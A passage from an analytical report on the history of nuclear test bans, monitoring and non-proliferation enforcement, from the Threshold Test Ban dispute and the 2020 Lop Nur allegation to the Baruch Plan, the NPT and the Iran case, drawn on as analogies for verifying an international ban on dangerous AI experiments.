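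The Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established and argued that the United States should never sign such agreements without ironclad verification. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the charge came from ignoring the difference between the two sites. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the accusers had known the charge was false, since the correct method had been published years before the treaty. That claim about motives is hard to check, but critics of the charge seem to have been right about the physics. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

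Even with the right formula, an estimate of a bomb's yield made from far away had a wide margin of error. *Test ban compliance*, a *Science* article of the time, reported that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification and that officials had turned to a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into the ground beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method works only if the country testing the bomb lets foreign technicians into its test site.

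The Soviet Union stopped all testing for 18 months from August 1985 and invited the United States to join. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) reports that the Reagan administration flatly rejected a complete ban. Without a matching American pause, the Soviet Union resumed testing, but its pause had made some cooperation possible. In 1986 a private group of American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set up seismic stations around Semipalatinsk, and they later fired three large chemical explosions to measure how well the ground carried seismic waves.

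In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each side used the cable method and compared the results with seismic readings. Seismologists now had an explosion of known size at each site to calibrate their formulas, and officials had seen that foreign inspectors could work at a secret test site without disaster. Negotiators wrote new verification rules, the US Senate approved the treaty in 1990, and it took effect that December.

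By then 16 years had passed since the signing, and each country had held about 300 more underground tests, by SWP's count. Neither side abandoned the limit over the accusation of cheating, which suggests that a ban can survive a long dispute about compliance. But the dispute began with a measurement error that the parties could have corrected much earlier by giving each other access to their test sites.

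### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. Countries negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any one of them could block agreement, and India did. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international group of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, notes that the talks there ended in August 1996 without consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

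The treaty's ratification rule again gives single states a veto. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, all with nuclear technology, have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 by 51 to 48, partly over doubts that it could be verified. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counted 188 signatures in September 2026, but signatures from other states cannot replace a missing ratification from one of the 44.

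The nuclear powers agree that the ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. The ban still allows "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. Both kinds of experiment can take place in the same tunnel, so an outsider who sees trucks and cables in a satellite image can't tell which kind is coming.

Signing the CTBT has some legal effect even before the treaty enters into force. Under general treaty law, a signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty while it decides whether to ratify. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council said publicly that a nuclear test would defeat the CTBT's purpose, according to Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The monitoring system already operates, but the formal procedure for resolving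 suspicions, including on-site inspections, is not yet available.

### The monitoring network

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs an International Monitoring System planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

| Type of station | What it picks up | Number planned |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves travelling through the ground | 170 |
| Infrasound | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear | 60 |
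| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive dust and, at some stations, radioactive gas | 80 |

Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation, counts 307 of these 337 facilities as certified and running. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts combine them to estimate when and where an event happened and how strong it was. The CTBTO passes the results to its members, who decide whether anyone has broken the ban.

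A seismic station can show that an explosion probably took place, but only radioactive material proves that it was nuclear. Seismic stations immediately registered North Korea's first test, in October 2006, though its yield was below one kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. After the larger test of 2009, no station in the network detected any, presumably because the rock trapped the gas.

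The network detected all six North Korean tests, the last in September 2017. This is a good record, but the cases were fairly easy. North Korea announced every test and held them all at one site, so nobody had to convince a sceptic that a test had taken place. Detection was also quick, because seismic waves cross the globe in minutes, whereas chemical weapons inspectors waited ten years to see what Syria had hidden.

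The system can now identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb and half the one kiloton its designers aimed for. Smaller explosions are harder to identify because their signals are weak and there are so many other small events. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and mines and quarries add blasts of their own. Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding sideways and produces stronger shear waves. The comparison is most reliable with clear records from several directions, but a very small event may leave a usable trace at only one station.

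A state can also muffle an underground explosion by "decoupling" it, which means setting off the device in a large chamber instead of against the rock, so that much less of the shock reaches distant sensors. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons compares this to a stealth aircraft looking small on radar (NNSA, 2026). A 2012 study by the US National Academies, cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), found that the best result on record cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, in salt. In harder rock, a factor of 20 to 40 is more likely. A bigger explosion needs a bigger chamber, which means more digging for satellites to detect.

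Weapons designers also learn less from small explosions. The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help to improve or check some more advanced designs. Testing a new hydrogen bomb at full power would require a far larger explosion, which the network would detect. The test ban therefore has the kind of safety margin that Scher and colleagues want for AI, because the violations that are hardest to detect are also the least valuable. A ban on AI experiments would have this margin only as long as dangerous experiments remain large.

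### Why the tests stopped

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then declared moratoria. Since then, only North Korea has held declared explosive tests, and it announced its own moratorium in 2018. Open nuclear testing has thus been rare for nearly three decades, even though the test-ban treaty has never taken effect.

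Detection explains some of this restraint. No government could hold a series of ordinary tests in secret today, so each can be fairly sure that its rivals are not getting ahead that way. But India announced its 1998 tests the same day it held them, so it did not mind being detected. Detection deters a state like that only if penalties follow.

One consequence of testing is disgrace. When France resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995, it met protests and consumer boycotts, and it stopped after six of the eight tests it had planned. But it may also have had the data it needed by then, so India offers better evidence. A former official in India's weapons programme said in 2009 that the hydrogen bomb it tested in 1998 had fallen short of its expected yield, which the government denied. If he was right, India has had a strong technical reason to test again and has not done so. By then it also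 had trade to lose, because the main nuclear suppliers had opened trade with India in 2008, partly because of its moratorium on testing. The possible loss of that trade resembles the outcasting that Hathaway and Shapiro describe, although the punishment has not been imposed.

Governments also hold back from testing because they fear that others would follow. Russia has said it is ready to test if the United States does, and the American moratorium allows testing to resume if another state tests. The experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that other nations would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The moratorium is therefore close to self-enforcing for the United States, which would lose its lead by testing. This reasoning works less well for China. SWP argues that China, which has conducted 45 tests and has poorer instruments, would gain the most if everyone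 resumed. If so, fear of reciprocal tests can't be its main reason for restraint.

The last explanation is that the leading powers no longer need to test. The United States has held 34 subcritical experiments since 1992, plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade, and spends $10 billion to $16 billion annually on maintaining its weapons without explosive tests. Supercomputers simulate the weapons, and scientists check the models against records from over a thousand past tests. Each year the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command assess whether the weapons can still be maintained this way. Advocates of testing reply that plutonium ages and that scientists can't answer every question about new designs from the old data.

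These explanations may all be partly true, and their importance may vary by country. Low need probably explains most of American restraint and little of India's. It is also the least encouraging explanation for advocates of an AI ban, because the United States gave up nuclear tests after conducting 1,054 of them, when another would have added little. Under an AI ban, companies and governments would have to stop while they expect the next experiment to be worth more than the last. They would also have no substitute comparable to subcritical experiments unless the agreement allowed smaller AI experiments.

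### The signal of 22 June 2020

Russia weakened the arrangement first by withdrawing its ratification in 2023 to match the status of the United States, although it remained a signatory. On 30 October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy does such work, and that the order might have referred to missile tests rather than nuclear explosions. The energy secretary soon played down the order. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that the United States cast the only vote against a UN committee resolution supporting the CTBT that autumn.

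Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, explained the order on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired. He told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests, and said China had held one on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. His statement (DiNanno, 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*) quotes Iklé's old question about what should follow detection. Trump's order was the nearest thing to an answer on testing, and is an example of what Iklé called restoration.

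The same day, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna used this statement to rebut the charge in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Another spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests.

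On 17 February a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The known tests at Lop Nur measured between 4.9 and 6.5 (Dengler, *Not My Fault*, 2026). Each whole step in magnitude means ten times more ground motion, so even the weakest known test shook the ground over a hundred times harder than this event.

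Floyd then issued a fuller statement, saying that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the size at which it can identify a test, and the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could take the first as clearing China, while the second leaves the question open.

Outside analysts have not settled the question either. The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a signal with strong compression waves, which would fit an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one station has a good record. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images. By mid-February no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to *Alleged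 Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM.

SWP makes the fullest case that China did test. It takes the American estimate of 10 tons and assumes that a chamber muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, to get a true yield of 200 to 400 tons, too much for a permitted experiment. This argument is partly circular, because the yield is suspiciously large only if China muffled the blast to hide it. SWP adds that a collapsing chamber could explain the second event, but the coordinates that Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, too far for an explosion and the collapse of its own chamber. The signals are so faint that the locations may be badly wrong, but in that case they can't place the first event at the test site with much confidence either.

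There are also reasons to take the charge seriously. China has much to learn from small tests, has built tunnels and roads at Lop Nur, and has not explained the signal. China and Russia also both declined an American invitation to send observers to the Nevada site. Zhao, an outside expert interviewed for NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), thought the accusation might rest on secret intelligence, but Yeaw would not say whether there was any. On the public evidence, a small test is possible but far from proven.

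### An ambiguous signal with no judge

A state that detects a faint tremor can't be sure whether it was a nuclear test, much as the companies in Green and Porter's model can't tell cheating from weak demand. In practice, the parties to the test ban have let ambiguous signals pass. They can tolerate this because a small test changes so little. A coalition that feared a single small AI experiment could not safely ignore such signals.

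Ambiguity also gives a government an excuse to resume testing. The American moratorium's clause about tests by others does not name anyone to decide whether such a test has happened, so the government that wants to resume can also be the one that finds the violation. China accuses the United States of doing this. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a ban with such an exception and no judge could end because of a false alarm. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian test near the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and a panel convened by the CIA agreed within months that it had not been a nuclear explosion. If relations had been worse at the time, the correction might have come too late to prevent a return to testing.

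Without a judge, states tend to side with their friends. Before the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected that states would not agree to name any country. European countries wanted the conference to express regret that Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty, and the United States wanted it to express concern about China. The non-aligned states, a large group outside the main alliances, were reluctant to criticise Russia, would not criticise China on American evidence, and had prepared language aimed at the United States.

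If the CTBT were in force, its members could send inspectors to look for freshly disturbed ground, radioactive gas and a buried cavity. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve the inspection. Under the chemical convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. Some of the gases decay within weeks, so an inspection six years later would find much less than one held that summer. A single controller would have started with the same faint seismic record. It might have been able to enter Lop Nur without a vote, but so would a coalition with better inspection rules, if China let the inspectors in. If China refused, a controller would need the means to force its way into a nuclear-armed state.

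Meanwhile, the United States is trying to improve its instruments. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, released harmless amounts of tracer material and recorded the blast with seismic, sound, electromagnetic and other sensors. Press reports in October described the experiment as mimicking a decoupled nuclear test, and it should help analysts recognise a muffled explosion. China has called the 2020 charge "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). Evidence from better American sensors may convince American analysts but not anyone who distrusts them.

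Joint measurement would be more convincing, as it was in 1988. In 2023 the head of NNSA proposed that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which could show immediately whether a chain reaction had occurred. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits could not establish what happened in June 2020, but they would make future faint signals from Lop Nur or Nevada easier to interpret. As of September, the Arms Control Association knew of no active American steps that year to resume explosive testing, though it believed the White House was still exploring its options.

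## Nuclear weapons: a world owner proposed, a coalition in its place

A test ban leaves states with the bombs they already have. In 1946 the United States proposed going much further and giving one world body control of everything dangerous in atomic energy, from uranium supplies to research on explosives. The Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two countries settled for a coalition instead, under a treaty in which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons but no single body can make them keep that promise.

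### Why the planners of 1946 gave up on inspection

In January 1946 a State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy internationally. Within two months they had unanimously rejected their first idea, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) saw "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone.

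They had several reasons. Much of the work of making fuel for power stations is also needed to make a bomb, so a country could switch from one to the other at any time. A single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors would also fail to recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. And a country that feared a rival's secret programme would have a motive to cheat by starting its own.

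The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any dangerous plant run by a country would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for. The AI monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would simplify inspection in the same way.

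The plan was plausible because no chain reaction was possible without uranium, so an authority that controlled uranium would control the whole technology. But the plan also relied on the consultants' mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible.

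The Authority would have owned the plants but had no army, so the response to a violation would have come from a coalition. Barnard and colleagues wanted violations to be obvious early enough for other nations to respond, "alone or in concert". They would have spread the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs and arm too.

### Punishment without a veto

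President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the idea of an international owner but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was automatic punishment, which Carnegie Endowment (2005) says went much further than the consultants had recommended.

In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for fixed penalties for specific acts, including possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property and interfering with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He worried about the delay in detecting violations, and estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.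 "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. But he did not propose an army for the Authority, so governments would still have had to punish violators themselves.

Critics, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, thought the veto was a distraction. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and that winning a vote would not help them if they were unwilling to fight. Their argument seems right when a great power itself breaks the treaty, but it is less convincing when one of its allies does, since Russia's vetoes made it harder to hold Syria to account.

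The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The Authority would start by surveying and taking control of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants' report published by Atomic Archive, assured Americans in its last part that they would still have the plants on their own soil if the plan collapsed halfway. Wallace explained that to Moscow it must have looked as if the United States wanted the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, before deciding whether to continue.

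The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would work out policing and sanctions. This would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check the others. The Dutch delegate was unimpressed and, according to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, pointed out that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925, but the major powers had kept large stocks of these weapons anyway. Gromyko later said that the Security Council could punish violators, which would have preserved the Soviet veto. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

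At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further.

### Competing explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed to anything that stopped him from getting a bomb. He had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Stalin did approve an offer of permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946, but within the Security Council system. A Soviet scientist had just warned that opposing all verification made the country's position look weak, so the offer may have been mostly for show.

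Others blame the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials also saw little urgency because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too primitive to catch up. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners.

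A third explanation would apply even to well-meaning governments. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb, while weaker ones would have left it afraid of a hidden programme. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They think saving it would have required a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a far milder rivalry over Europe and Asia.

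The third explanation is the most troubling for an AI ban because states would have to open their most sensitive sites to a coalition just as they would to a single controller. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later history supports this, although the partial measures mostly targeted countries weaker than the two that had failed to agree.

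The United States could also have tried to become the single controller by force. Several American generals wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, an occasional pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. The United States did not try this because its public was tired of fighting, it had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. The United States did not become a world authority during its four years as the only nuclear power, so the winner of a race to advanced AI might not become one either, unless its lead were more decisive.

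### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire any. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, which could have weakened it as the end approached, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

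The IAEA's inspectors check the nuclear material that members without nuclear weapons declare. They aim to notice if roughly one bomb's worth goes missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency tries to detect the loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent reactor fuel, and a year if the uranium still needs enrichment. These limits roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into a bomb, because the agency tries to detect a violation before it is finished. Nobody can yet estimate with any confidence how long a banned AI experiment would take.

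Accounting for declared material does not reveal a secret plant. In 1997, after the discoveries in Iraq described below, the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors take environmental samples more widely and visit more places at a day's notice or less. The protocol is voluntary, and most countries have accepted it.

Countries that export nuclear technology also restrict who can buy it. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, which agree on guidelines for what to withhold from buyers that do not accept safeguards. Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws, and the group cannot punish one that ignores them. The controls have made secret programmes slower and more expensive, but not impossible.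 The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded them with a private network that used companies in several countries to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

When inspectors find a problem, the IAEA's board of 35 governments decides by majority vote whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement. No member has a veto. The board can suspend the agency's technical help to that country, but only the Security Council or states acting on their own can impose heavier punishment.

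### Nine nuclear states, not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

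Supporters of the NPT often cite this gap as evidence of success, but Kennedy was describing a possibility while arguing for a test ban. Warnings like his were based largely on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries never wanted one enough to pay for it. West Germany and Japan also had American protection. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by joining a treaty against them, so members would show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

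Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the gap, although no statistical correction can fully account for what a government privately wanted. The treaty probably helped by letting neighbours see that they were all holding back, but nobody knows how many countries it kept from building nuclear weapons.

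### Four members that broke the rules

Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all joined the NPT and then did nuclear work in secret.

| Case | Detection lag | Judge | Punisher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq to 1991 | About 10 years | IAEA board and Security Council | Security Council, after a US-led war over Kuwait | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Iraq in 2003 | No active programme to detect | United States and Britain | US-led invasion | Investigators found no revived programme |
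| North Korea | About 3 years | IAEA board | United States, later the Security Council | First bomb test in 2006 |
| Libya | About 20 years for the earliest work | Libya confessed | Mainly the United States | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| Iran | About 17 years for enrichment | IAEA board | Security Council, United States, Europe and Israel | No bomb test, but inspectors have lost track of its uranium |

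Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq then began a secret effort to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the country's main nuclear centre but saw only the declared buildings. Inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War discovered that Iraq had been separating uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had dropped soon after the Second World War. Few people had been looking for it, the problem Barnard and colleagues had foreseen in 1946.

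In the later Iraqi case, enforcement erred in the opposite direction. Inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme by 1998. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival, but the United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, citing Iraq's weapons programmes. American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The shared inspectorate was right, but its most powerful member overruled it. A single controller that trusted bad intelligence could make the same mistake, with no independent inspectorate to contradict it.

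North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear sites until 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. Instead, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

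The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its final withdrawal from the NPT, which lets members leave with three months' notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test, 14 years after other countries learned of the violation. This is the clearest case of countries detecting a violation but failing to enforce the ban.

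Libya's case ended better for the coalition. Libya had done undeclared nuclear work since the early 1980s and later bought enrichment equipment from the Khan network. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already negotiating with the two governments and wanted to end American sanctions. That December he gave up the programme and let them remove the equipment. The invasion of Iraq earlier that year may also have frightened him, though historians disagree about how much.

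In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi with the help of NATO air power. North Korea's foreign ministry said the Libyan disarmament deal had been a way to prepare the country for invasion. The coalition had kept its side of the nuclear deal, but a leader considering a similar one would care more about how Gaddafi died. Punishment works better when a state can expect to be safe after it complies.

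### Iran

Iran began work on enrichment centrifuges in 1985, and an Iranian opposition group exposed its hidden plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council, the United States and the European Union imposed increasingly severe sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Under those limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months, so the other countries would have longer to react.

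The deal also had a clever way to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect Iran. If any of the other parties complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The negotiators had planned for Iranian cheating, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. European governments objected to the withdrawal, but many European companies left Iran rather than risk losing access to the American market. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent usual for weapons.

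On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined the 12-day conflict. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, complaining that it had not condemned the attacks. That September, Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. The procedure had bypassed their vetoes but could not make them apply the sanctions, much as Baruch's critics had predicted.

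A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear sites. In June an interim deal between the United States and Iran raised hopes of new inspections. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said they would happen (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). By late October inspectors still had no access to the key facilities.

The attacks destroyed equipment, but they also deprived the outside world of its best source of information. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. That would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The agency can no longer establish how much uranium there is or where it is.

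In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry replied that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto new sanctions.

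### What sanctions and strikes achieve

Sanctions may be more effective than these four cases suggest. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that they work mainly by deterring countries from starting a weapons programme. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against would-be nuclear powers much more credible. Governments that depended on American trade or protection could then expect a heavy penalty for starting a programme, so they didn't start one. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions seldom stopped them.

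Miller tested this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries depended on American protection, and both began weapons programmes before the American threat was well established. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States threatened their alliance. Taiwan shut down a research reactor under American pressure in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States.

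Other factors, including the NPT itself, might explain why fewer countries started programmes after the 1970s. Still, if Miller is right, a coalition against dangerous AI experiments should make its penalties clear before anyone invests heavily in a forbidden project. It should also expect those penalties to fail against a government that is already committed.

Military force has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. A state's willingness to attack thus depends on who is building the bomb as well as on whether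 someone has broken a rule. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they found that strikes could delay a programme, but only under limited conditions.

Osirak is the most disputed example. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli attack pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme with much stronger political support, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 is a better case for strikes, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The outcomes may have differed because Syria depended on foreign help and a single building that was hard to replace, while Iraq had its own scientists and several possible methods. A large data center is also hard to replace, but a stolen copy of a model or a new algorithm can survive if the data center is bombed.

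### One member does most of the punishing

The United States appears in nearly all of these cases. It passed the sanctions laws that Miller studied, protected the allies that might otherwise have built bombs, negotiated with North Korea and Libya, and bombed Iran. The IAEA supplied much of the evidence, but its reports would have had far less effect without American trade, money and military power behind them.

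Rivals sometimes cooperated. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Moscow alerted Washington. The United States and several European countries put pressure on South Africa, which did not carry out the test but went on to build its bombs. The two superpowers could cooperate even during their own arms race because neither wanted more nuclear states.

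But enforcement by one dominant member follows that member's interests. The United States tolerated Israel's weapons. It also set aside its sanctions on Pakistan during the 1980s, when it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut off aid in 1990 after those forces had left. When the United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, none of the other parties could punish it. This fits Levenstein and Suslow's warning that small members of a cartel can hardly discipline a dominant one.

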